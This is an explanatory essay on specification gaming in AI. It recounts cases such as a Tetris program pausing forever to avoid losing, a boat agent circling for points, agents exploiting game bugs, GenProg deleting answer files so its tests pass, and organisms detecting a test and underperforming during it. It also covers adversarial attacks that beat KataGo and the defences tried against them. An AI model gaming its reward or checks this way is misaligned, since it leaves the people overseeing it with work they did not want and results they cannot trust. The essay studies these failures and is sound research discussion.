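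The Nintendo Entertainment System, a games console from the 1980s, has 2,048 bytes of working memory. Each byte holds a number from 0 to 255, and games usually store values such as the score, the level and the player's position in fixed places. Murphy played each game briefly and recorded his button presses, which an emulator could replay to recover the contents of memory at every frame. He assumed that winning always increases some value in memory.

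A single byte of memory is often not enough to measure progress. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the level number falls when the player advances from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1. Murphy therefore compared a list of bytes in order of importance, as a dictionary compares letters. One state of memory ranks below another if it has the smaller number at the first location on the list where the two differ. With the list ⟨world, level⟩, (1, 4) ranks below (2, 1).

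The learning program builds such a list one location at a time. It looks at pairs of consecutive frames whose values match at every location already on the list. It adds a new location only if its value never falls from the first frame of a pair to the second, and rises in at least one pair. The program chooses at random among the locations that qualify, so repeated runs give different lists. It stops when no location qualifies.

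Some useful values, such as Mario's horizontal position, occasionally fall when the player has to go round an obstacle. The program therefore also learns from short stretches of the recording and from widely spaced frames. To weight each list, it sorts all the values the list took during the recording and finds how far up the sorted order the values from the first and last frames lie. The weight is the last frame's position in that order minus the first frame's, or zero if the result is negative. A list that climbs steadily from bottom to top gets a weight near 1.

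A second program plays the game by trial and error on the emulator, which can save a position and return to it. The program keeps about 40 possible sequences of future button presses, most of them built from ten-frame pieces of Murphy's own play. Each sequence lasts up to 800 frames, or 13 seconds. The program tries the sequences out, commits to the ten frames that lead to the best results under the weighted lists, and repeats.

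### Pausing before defeat

This method worked well on the first levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, but Murphy called it "awful" at *Tetris*. The player fits falling blocks together to complete rows, which then disappear, and loses when the pile reaches the top. Every block placed earns a few points, so the program stacked blocks as quickly as possible and never completed a row. Just before the block that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

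A simplified version of the objective shows why the program pauses. Suppose it has learned the list ⟨score, timer⟩, and memory now holds (120, 57). If the next block lands, the game ends and the score returns to zero, giving perhaps (0, 0). If the program pauses, the score stays at 120 while the timer, which some games keep running during a pause, advances, giving (120, 58). Pausing ranks above the present state, and losing ranks far below it. The same comparison holds at the next step, so the program stays paused. Murphy did find timers of this kind among the objectives learned from Tetris, but pausing would rank above losing even if no values changed during the pause.

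Pausing was the best choice available at that moment, but the program had not played optimally under its own objective. Completing rows also earns points, and a search that looked further ahead might have kept the game going much longer. The bad stacking was partly poor play, but the pause was a failure of the objective, because nothing in it required the game to continue. The program could pause because Murphy had pressed the start button, which also pauses the game, to get through the opening menus, and the program could reuse pieces of his play.

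In *Bubble Bobble*, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles, the program made better use of the pause button. In trouble on its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames while it rejected one set of possible futures after another. When it found a good one, it resumed play and killed three monsters in quick succession.

Other odd behaviour had various causes:

- Mario jumped into an easy pit at the start of one level. Murphy's explanation is that the objective did not count lives, and that going back one screen cost little when the other options looked poor.
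- Mario bounced off an enemy that was above him and used the extra height to reach a platform. The game treats any contact while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is overhead. This is a bug in the game, but using it helped Mario towards the goal Murphy had in mind.
- During development, the program sometimes filled all its possible futures with pressing no buttons, because internal timers rose while it waited. Murphy limited how much weight any one piece of play could gain and made sure that some futures were always random.
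- In *The Karate Kid*, the player wins by reducing the opponent's health, which an objective made only of rising values cannot express. The program wasted its strongest kicks and often faced the wrong way.

Murphy also found an ordinary bug in his scoring code, which gave credit to objectives that started high, including some that then fell steadily. Mario kept getting stuck on a ledge with four coins, so Murphy spent about six weekends improving the search. He noticed the error only when he began writing the paper. After he corrected the weights, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down and finished the level.

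He did not fix the pausing. He could have removed the start button from the program's options, but wrote that he did not "feel good about simply blacklisting it", since he wanted a method that needed no special knowledge of any game. He suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, which would give it the search time it had gained by pausing in *Bubble Bobble*.

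## Documented cases in video games and Go

In 2016, researchers who trained agents with deep learning began to publish their own cases. Most described the training method and gave scores, so their accounts are easier to check than Lenat's. Most of the agents did what they were trained to do, which was to raise a score or win a game, so whether anything failed depends on what the researchers wanted the score for.

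### A boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

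The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps so that it reached them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

As with the porter's pick-up bonus, the agent could collect the same reward repeatedly. If every target is worth the same, a boat that circles the lagoon and hits three targets per lap needs N/3 laps to match the score of a boat that hits N targets and finishes the race. Its score then keeps rising as long as the game runs.

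Later accounts differ on where the fault lay. In their DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues call the targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That implies someone had added a bonus to an existing reward for finishing, but in OpenAI's account the score for hitting targets was already part of the game, and the researchers used it as a stand-in for racing. The difference affects the repair, because Ng's rule for shaping rewards would make circling worth nothing, but someone would still have to write a reward for finishing. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), from a textbook on value alignment, follows OpenAI in treating the score as a proxy for winning, although it wrongly calls CoastRunners an Atari game.

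The agent did nothing wrong by the standard of its score, but the benchmark failed because OpenAI wanted it to measure racing performance, and it would have ranked an agent that never finished the race above the human players. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm and near-harm from AI, files the case under failures and limitations and lists its timing as "post-deployment", which is odd for an internal experiment that harmed nobody.

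Clark and Amodei suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or having people rate its attempts. They thought very little such feedback might have stopped the circling, though later agents also learned to fool reward models trained on human judgements. They also suggested letting an agent infer from many similar games what a game of this type normally rewards. But they warned that an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor matter in a setting where it was dangerous.

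The post is first-hand and came with a video, but it gives no raw scores, number of human players or details of training.

### The first floor of Elevator Action

Atari's console games of the 1970s and 1980s became a standard test for reinforcement learning. An agent typically receives the screen image and the score, and chooses joystick movements. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained agents on 61 of these games for 200 million frames each. In several games, the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small, steady reward and spent the rest of its training repeating it.

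In *Bank Heist*, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent collected the same bonus over and over until time ran out. Very similar behaviour was reported in *Elevator Action*, a game in which a spy works down through a building, but without details. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a catalogue of such cases, adds that the agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy repeatedly.

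The Atari loops look like the boat's, except that the boat earned more by looping than it could have by finishing the course. Toromanoff and colleagues call the Atari loops "sub-optimal", meaning that the agents could have scored more by playing on. In *Bank Heist*, the human record is 82,058 points. Judged by the game's own score, the agents were playing badly because they had not explored enough.

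However, the agents did not train on the game's own score. Like many researchers at the time, Toromanoff and colleagues clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring. A kill worth 100 points and a bonus worth 5,000 would then count equally. The researchers blame clipping for the agent's play in *Bowling*, where it learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. A perfect game earns one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Clipping may also have made the first floor of *Elevator Action* more attractive than the rest of the building, but no experiment in the paper separates this effect from poor exploration.

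The time limits did not stop these loops. Toromanoff and colleagues let games run for up to 100 hours and ended one early only after five minutes without reward. An agent that kept earning reward by killing the same enemy would never trigger that rule.

### Nearly a million points at Q*bert

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to change their colour, and moves to the next round when all have changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s on this game and seven others. Their program starts with a random neural network and makes 798 copies, adding random noise to each. Each copy plays one game. The program then averages the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving the best ones more weight, and repeats the process from the result.

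After the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors, one of the three *Q\*bert* runs produced a network that exploited a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next round, but the platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before the limit of 25,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the game's behaviour.

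The trick was unreliable. In 30 test games that differed only in how long the agent waited before its first move, the network finished with a low score in 22. The average was 263,242, consistent with eight scores near a million and 22 low ones. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

Another *Q\*bert* agent found an unintended strategy that didn't rely on a bug. It let an enemy come close and then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat the cycle indefinitely. The game's designers presumably meant extra lives to help players finish levels, but the agent used them to keep scoring without finishing any.

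Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the discovery of the bug as one of their paper's contributions rather than as a failure, citing it as evidence that a basic evolution strategy can find solutions nobody had expected. But the average score of 263,242 is a poor measure of skill at *Q\*bert*, since most of it came from the bug. It is also well below the best human score, which Toromanoff and colleagues list as 2.4 million, though the human player was not limited to 28 minutes.

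### Nudging the pinball table

Nudging the table is a legitimate skill in pinball, but a real machine has a tilt sensor that penalises anyone who shakes it too hard. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues described an agent that avoided this penalty in Atari's version, and *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes their description. The agent first moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers. It then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely, without setting off the tilt.

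The simulated table has a tilt rule, but it did not stop a kind of nudging that would be hard to keep up on a real machine. The agent had found an excellent way to score, but the result did not show whether it could follow a moving ball and time the flippers.

A loop of this kind also makes scores hard to compare, because the total depends mainly on how long the game lasts. Toromanoff and colleagues found that several leading agents had nearly identical scores at *Video Pinball* because all were still playing when the usual 30-minute limit ended the game. They do not mention whether those agents nudged the table. They also found that the score counter resets to zero at a million, which the emulator records as a reward of −1,000,000. A very successful agent can therefore have a lower published score than a weak one. Clipping turns that loss into −1, so it would have little effect on training.

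### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

Unlike the Atari games, OpenAI's hide-and-seek game was built for learning agents, but the agents still found moves that OpenAI had not expected. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

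A game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move during the first 96, and nobody received any reward. After that, each hider received +1 per step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. There was no reward for touching a box or ramp. Both teams learned by playing against each other, so each new strategy by one side changed the problem for the other:

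- At first the agents learned to chase and run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes and lock them.
- After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in.
- Ten million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move.
- At around 380 million games, the seekers started to "surf". They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the shelter.
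- The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes before building. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this at 458 million games.

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps. Surfing was possible because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this whether or not the agent was touching the ground. If the agent was holding the box underneath it, the box moved too. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across the floor this way, because there is nothing to push against.

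The agents also exploited the physics in other ways. According to the catalogue's summary of OpenAI's report, hiders found a flaw in how objects touch that let them remove the ramps from the arena. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and ran out of the arena and out of sight. Baker and colleagues responded by giving a reward of −10 to agents that went too far outside the play area.

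The researchers saw surfing as both progress and a problem. Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was unexpected but "exciting when it did" happen, and in their paper the researchers count it as one of six stages in the agents' progress. In the closing discussion, however, they list surfing among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. In its post about the project, *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI likewise presents the strategies as a success but warns that agents often exploit an environment in unintended ways.

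Both views are reasonable. OpenAI wanted to see whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools, and a seeker on a box was using the box as a tool to find hiders. But Baker and colleagues also valued the game for its realistic physics, and a skill that depends on unrealistic physics would be useless to a robot.

### Programs that pass at Go

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player may pass instead, and two passes in a row normally end the game. *Specification Gaming Examples* has a one-sentence entry, sourced to a 2019 talk by Chew, for a reimplementation of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was an allowed move. The entry gives no score, board size or explanation, so it is unclear whether the scoring favoured passing, which would make this specification gaming, or the program had merely got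 stuck.

A much better documented case also depends on passing. Go players rarely continue until every doomed stone has been captured. Instead, they agree which stones are dead, meaning that the opponent could certainly capture them, and remove them before counting. Dead stones are hard for programs to identify, so programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive. An empty area then counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. Experienced players would hardly think to spell out the human convention, as with the ban on promoting a pawn to a king.

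Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that checks what might follow. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. The attacker began as a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to find the move it would play, but had no access to the network's internal values. The researchers first trained it against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

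The attacker learned to secure one corner and leave stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Any human player would regard those stones as dead. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. The attacker scored its corner, while KataGo got nothing for the empty points in its area because the attacker's stones were still there.

The attack worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker was weak at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily.

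### The Go players' objection

The first version of the paper was titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, and its abstract claimed a win rate above 50% against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be "near-superhuman". In a discussion of the same title on the forum LessWrong, Go players objected that KataGo would have won the example games under any rules that people use. One commenter argued that KataGo's developers had built it for human players, who would be annoyed by an opponent that insisted on capturing every dead stone. On this view, KataGo had done what its users wanted despite a badly chosen scoring rule, and the researchers should have congratulated it. The commenter later added that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

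One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. During training, KataGo did use a modified version of Tromp-Taylor that ignores some dead stones, but only those that could not survive even if their owner made unlimited moves in a row. The stray stones in the example games did not meet that test, so the attacker would have won those games under every area-scoring rule set that KataGo supported. An option that makes KataGo pass sooner as a courtesy to human opponents was also switched off.

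Another commenter accepted most of this but doubted that it revealed a defect. Positions with so many stray stones are rare in normal games, so the network had probably had little training on them. A modest amount of search solves the problem, because the program then finds that it would lose if both sides passed. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' page of example games, supports this point. It puts the attack's limit at about 8 visits a move, where the attacker still won 87.8% of games, and people normally run KataGo with far more visits than that.

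As the author said, KataGo lost under the rules it was set to follow, so it failed by the written specification. But the Go players were right that this specification differed from the game people care about. If either program gamed the rules, it was the attacker, which won in a way Go players would not call winning. Even that judgment depends on whose intentions count, as it did with Eurisko's fleet, because the researchers had wanted an attacker that beat KataGo by any legal means.

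### A second attack without the technicality

Wang and colleagues then removed the scoring issue. They modified KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely safe territory. The change hardly affected KataGo's strength, and the passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the modified version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training.

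The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The attack also works on the ordinary version of KataGo:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
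| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and a co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer (Tseng, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. KataGo's main developer, David Wu, independently confirmed both attacks, and other players have used the second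 one against several other Go programs.

The second attack answered the complaint about a technicality, as one LessWrong commenter acknowledged. Losing a huge group of stones is bad under every version of the rules, human or computer, so KataGo should avoid it under both the specification and the intended goal. In the terms of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, this is a robustness problem, not a specification problem. It shows that a program can have a correct objective and still fail badly at it. The passing attack is the better example of a gap in the rules, although it beat only a weakened KataGo.

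### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games in positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the ring attack.

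Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others. KataGo's developers had by then added more positions, including some from attacks that players had found online. A new ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits against the version from the end of 2023 by exploiting a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. The attack worked even though KataGo had trained with that rule and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids.

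For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round they trained it against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. But the last attacker won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits, and a separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defence, won 81% at 512 visits. Each attacker built a slightly different ring. The differences hardly matter to a human defender, but what KataGo had learned about one ring did not carry over well to the next.

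For their last defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and this might have made large rings hard to recognise. They trained a Go program of professional strength that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself. Such a program always faces an opponent that misjudges rings in the same way, so it may rarely lose a game because of one.

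## What the catalogues collected and what they can show

Many cases of specification gaming take up a sentence or two in a paper about something else, and some never appeared in one. From 2015 onwards, several people gathered these reports into lists.

### From a forum post to a master list

Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, posted one of the earliest lists, *Examples of AI's behaving badly* (2015), on the forum LessWrong. Its six cases include Murphy's paused game of *Tetris*, Eurisko's credit-taking heuristic, and a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball, so it stood beside the ball and vibrated against it. Two of the cases date from 2016 and 2017, so Armstrong must have added to the post later.

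Gwern Branwen put a longer list at the end of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, offering better examples than the tank story. Branwen considers a wrong reward more worrying than biased training data, because more data will not correct it and a better algorithm will only maximise it more effectively. In one example, trainers rewarded dolphins for finding rubbish and dead gulls in their tank, and the dolphins then made rubbish and hunted live gulls. The list also includes three stories that the researcher Alex Irpan had heard from colleagues, along with his warning that they were second-hand.

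Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for researchers who work with simulated evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the stories come from people who were involved. Only two of the paper's four groups of anecdotes concern specification failure. One covers measures of success that did not capture what the researcher wanted, and the other covers bugs that evolution exploited. The remaining two groups cover solutions that were better than expected and results that resembled living things.

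In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna combined the existing lists into a master list of 30 entries. She announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and anyone could submit more examples through a form. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list made no later than April 2024, has 62 entries. Of these, 14 cite Lehman and colleagues' collection, 10 credit Branwen and 2 credit Armstrong. The lists draw on one another, so a story that appears in three of them may have only one source.

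The master list is meant only for specification gaming, and Krakovna's announcement limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Krakovna judged whether each submission fitted and shortened or clarified some descriptions. This work took roughly ten hours for the first 50 or so entries, which is enough time to apply the rule but not to trace every story to its origin.

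It is not always clear which cases fit the rule. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) describes an entry about a program that rated skin lesions as more likely to be cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. The later copy does not have this entry, perhaps because the fault was in the photographs rather than the objective. Yet it keeps a similar case, in which neural networks were evolved to tell food from poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating.

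### Sixty-two entries

The table sorts the 62 entries by the four gaps that the porter's game illustrated. An entry counts as a game if it is set in a board game, a video game or a sport.

| Gap | Games | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing rule | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A score that stands in for the goal | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| A bug in the simulator or other software | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| An evaluator that can be fooled | 5 | 4 | 9 |
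| None of these | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 34 | 62 |

The line between the first two rows is largely a matter of judgement. In one entry, an agent that could redesign its own body grew legs so long that it reached the goal by falling forward. This counts here as a missing rule, because nothing limited the length of the legs. In another, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, and they grew tall and fell over. That counts as a poor score, although the behaviour is nearly the same. Someone else could easily move five or six entries between these rows.

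Other entries are just as hard to classify. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by simulated evolution, once deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave a perfect score for empty output. The table lists this as fooling the evaluator, but it could equally be listed as a missing ban on deleting files. In two further entries, researchers evolved electronic circuits that depended on quirks of one chip or on radio signals from nearby computers. Branwen questions whether such circuits belong with the other entries, since they worked as intended.

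Entries also differ in how much they cover. The hide-and-seek entry covers four exploits, while Murphy's program and Sims's creatures have three entries each.

None of the 62 entries involves chess, so the story of the pawn and the king is not among them, and it is also missing from Armstrong's and Branwen's lists. Every entry names an original source, and the pawn story has none. An informal source would not have kept it out of the master list, since Krakovna accepted a tweet and a comment on the website Hacker News, and neither would its age, since the list goes back to 1983.

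### Errors in the retelling

Some descriptions changed as they passed from list to list. In one early case, the rider of a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away. In Armstrong's version the bicycle rides in tiny circles near its starting point, whereas in the master list it circles the goal. Both cite the same paper by Randløv and Alstrøm. Armstrong's version fits the reward better, because a bicycle circling near the start approaches the goal for half of each lap and loses nothing during the other half, while a circle centred on the goal never brings it any closer.

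The master list also describes Eurisko's heavily armoured winning fleet as "stationary and defenseless ships".

The entry called "Superweapons", about the online space game *Elite Dangerous*, has a more serious problem. After an update in 2016, computer-controlled ships began to attack players with weapons the designers had never made, such as a railgun that fired as fast as a pulse laser. The game's developer, Frontier, blamed a networking fault. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* (2016) quoted this explanation but also said that the AI was "building entirely new WMDs". The AI Incident Database filed the article as an incident, and Armstrong and Krakovna both listed the case.

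Mark Allen, a programmer at Frontier, explained the fault in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, a thread on the company's forum. Each weapon in the game has a block of 40 to 50 values, such as its range and rate of fire, and a pointer to where that block is stored in memory. When a computer-controlled ship passed from one player's machine to another's, the pointer could end up at a different weapon's block. A railgun might then use the values of a shotgun-like weapon and trigger 12 shots at once. Another part of the program still treated it as a railgun, so it fired 12 railgun shots. Players' own ships never change machines, so they never acquired the hybrid weapons.

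The hybrids came from an ordinary bug, so the table puts the case under none of the four gaps. The process involved no learning, and no search picked the hybrids because they won fights. A commenter on Armstrong's post worked this out after finding Allen's explanation, and added that players had described the weapons as random and fairly rare, which would be odd if the ships had learned to exploit the fault. The commenter also attributed one other case to biased data and found that the remaining four held up. Years later, the master list still had the entry, with a quotation that mentions the networking fault.

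The status of another entry depends on what a game's programmers intended. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores chambers and collects keys and treasure. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent using one recorded human game. The agent started near the end of the recording. Each time at least 20% of its attempts matched the human score from that point, training moved the start slightly earlier, until the agent was playing the whole game. It scored 74,500 against the recording's 71,500 by picking up extra diamonds. It also took a key that had reappeared, which let it follow a different route.

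The notes to the project's code, OpenAI's *atari-reset*, attribute the key to "a flaw in the emulator", the software that imitates the old console. In their paper, Salimans and Chen instead call it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", and explain that enough time had passed for the key to return. The master list repeats the first explanation but adds that the key may be intentional. The table counts it as a bug. If the game's programmers meant keys to return, though, the agent only discovered something about the game that the researchers didn't know, and the key does not belong on the list.

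### One loophole and fifty

Krakovna argues that the list is valuable mainly because seeing many cases together makes it harder to believe that closing loopholes one by one is enough. People who hear about a single case tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole, and it usually does look obvious in hindsight, but Krakovna argues that fifty loopholes are much less obvious.

The weakness of this argument is that the fifty loopholes come from dozens of separate projects. No designer had to foresee them all. What would count against patching is a single project in which closing one loophole led to another, and Lehman and colleagues describe several:

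- Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The next creatures were long poles with a heavy top, which kicked off and turned upside down.
- Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, and the next result broke a different law of physics, at which point they ended the collaboration.
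- Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, by testing each mutant separately and deleting any that beat its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop copying themselves. When Ofria varied the inputs, they evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so that many passed the test by luck.

Ofria's third repair, which tracked copying rates along each line of descent, worked. Randomising the order of food and poison fixed the experiment that used them, and after Sims patched the simulator's bugs, the creatures evolved realistic ways to move. The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than Krakovna's. A designer should expect several rounds of repair, but in a small simulated task, where someone can watch the result and start again, the repairs often succeed.

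The lists are more persuasive when they show the same failure in unrelated projects. The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat all exploited a repeatable reward for an intermediate step, in cases spanning nearly 20 years. Programs crashed a game to avoid losing in the tic-tac-toe competition of 1997 and in a strategy game that Salge and colleagues described in 2008. Stalling also recurs. The paused game of *Tetris* resembles two cases on Branwen's list. An agent playing *Ultimate Mortal Kombat 3* wore down its first opponent, then paced back and forth until time ran out, so it never faced the second. An agent that Peter Whidden trained on *Pokémon* received a penalty for losing battles, and after a loss it did not press the button that continues the game. A designer planning to add a bonus for each step, or a penalty for losing, can look up what happened when others did so.

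### The runs that nobody submits

People submit a run to a catalogue only when something odd happens in it, so the catalogue has no total from which to work out a rate. If one way of writing rewards went wrong in 10 projects out of 10,000 and another in 10 out of 20, each would contribute ten entries. For the same reason, the 22 bugs in the table don't show that bugs are a more common cause of gaming than evaluators that can be fooled. Bugs may only be easier to notice. The count of 28 games may likewise reflect how often researchers use games.

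Entertaining cases are also more likely to be passed on. Krakovna says her list is popular partly because it is fun to read, and Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection. An agent that played almost correctly and gained a few undeserved points might not be noticed, and would make a dull story if it were.

Publishing habits, by contrast, keep cases out of the record. Lehman and colleagues say that papers usually report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and that reviewers often penalise authors who do otherwise. Researchers fix the bug, run the experiment again and leave the episode out. Catalogues may therefore make gaming look more dramatic than it usually is while missing most of the cases. Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and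 what they did select, but this is a judgement from experience, and they suggest a survey to measure how often surprises of any kind occur.

Catalogues are also poor at revealing trends. In the master list, 32 of the 62 entries are dated 2017 to 2019, none 2020 and one 2021. This pattern more likely reflects the list's appearance in 2018 than a peak and near-disappearance of specification gaming. According to a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a burst of attention brought in a number of new submissions. The later fall may mean that contributors lost interest, or that the surviving copy dates from well before 2024.

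A catalogue also cannot show which designs avoid the problem. Four of the entries describe agents that fooled a reward model in an Atari game, and several others describe agents that exploited an Atari game's own score. Those counts are no reason to prefer either kind of reward. To compare them, researchers would have to train agents with each kind on the same games, decide in advance what counts as gaming the reward, and report every run.

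## What theory says about when a score can be gamed

Two agents from the 1990s repeatedly collected a bonus for progress without getting anywhere, as the invented porter did with its parcel. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. This is the bicycle agent from the catalogues, and its reward had no penalty for riding away from the goal. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. That settles the catalogues' disagreement in favour of Armstrong's version, although circles of that size are not tiny.

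The other agent was the soccer-playing robot that vibrated against the ball. David Andre and Astro Teller had rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* cites a personal communication to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell. The story is second-hand, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm described their own agent. The 1999 paper also contains a theorem about how to give such bonuses safely.

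### The arithmetic of riding in circles

Suppose the bicycle's circle takes four steps. The first two bring it closer to the goal and earn 1 point each, and the other two take it back and earn nothing. With a discount γ of 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its value for every step the agent has to wait for it. The first lap is worth 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 points, and each later lap is worth 0.99⁴ times the one before. Circling forever is therefore worth

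1.99 / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 50.5.

The agent could instead take the two progress steps and then a third step that reaches the goal and earns a reward of 10. That is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 10 ≈ 11.8, which is less than circling is worth, so the best policy is to circle.

A designer could raise the reward for reaching the goal, but it would have to be nearly 50 before riding there was worth more than circling. Heavier discounting would also work in this example. With γ = 0.9, circling is worth only 5.5 and riding to the goal is worth 10. But at that rate, a goal 50 steps away would be worth about 0.05 points at the start, so the agent would have little reason to go there.

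### A bonus that the agent pays back

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is the rule that cured the porter's pick-up bonus, under which a step from s to s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The number Φ(s), called the potential of s, is higher for states that look more promising. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

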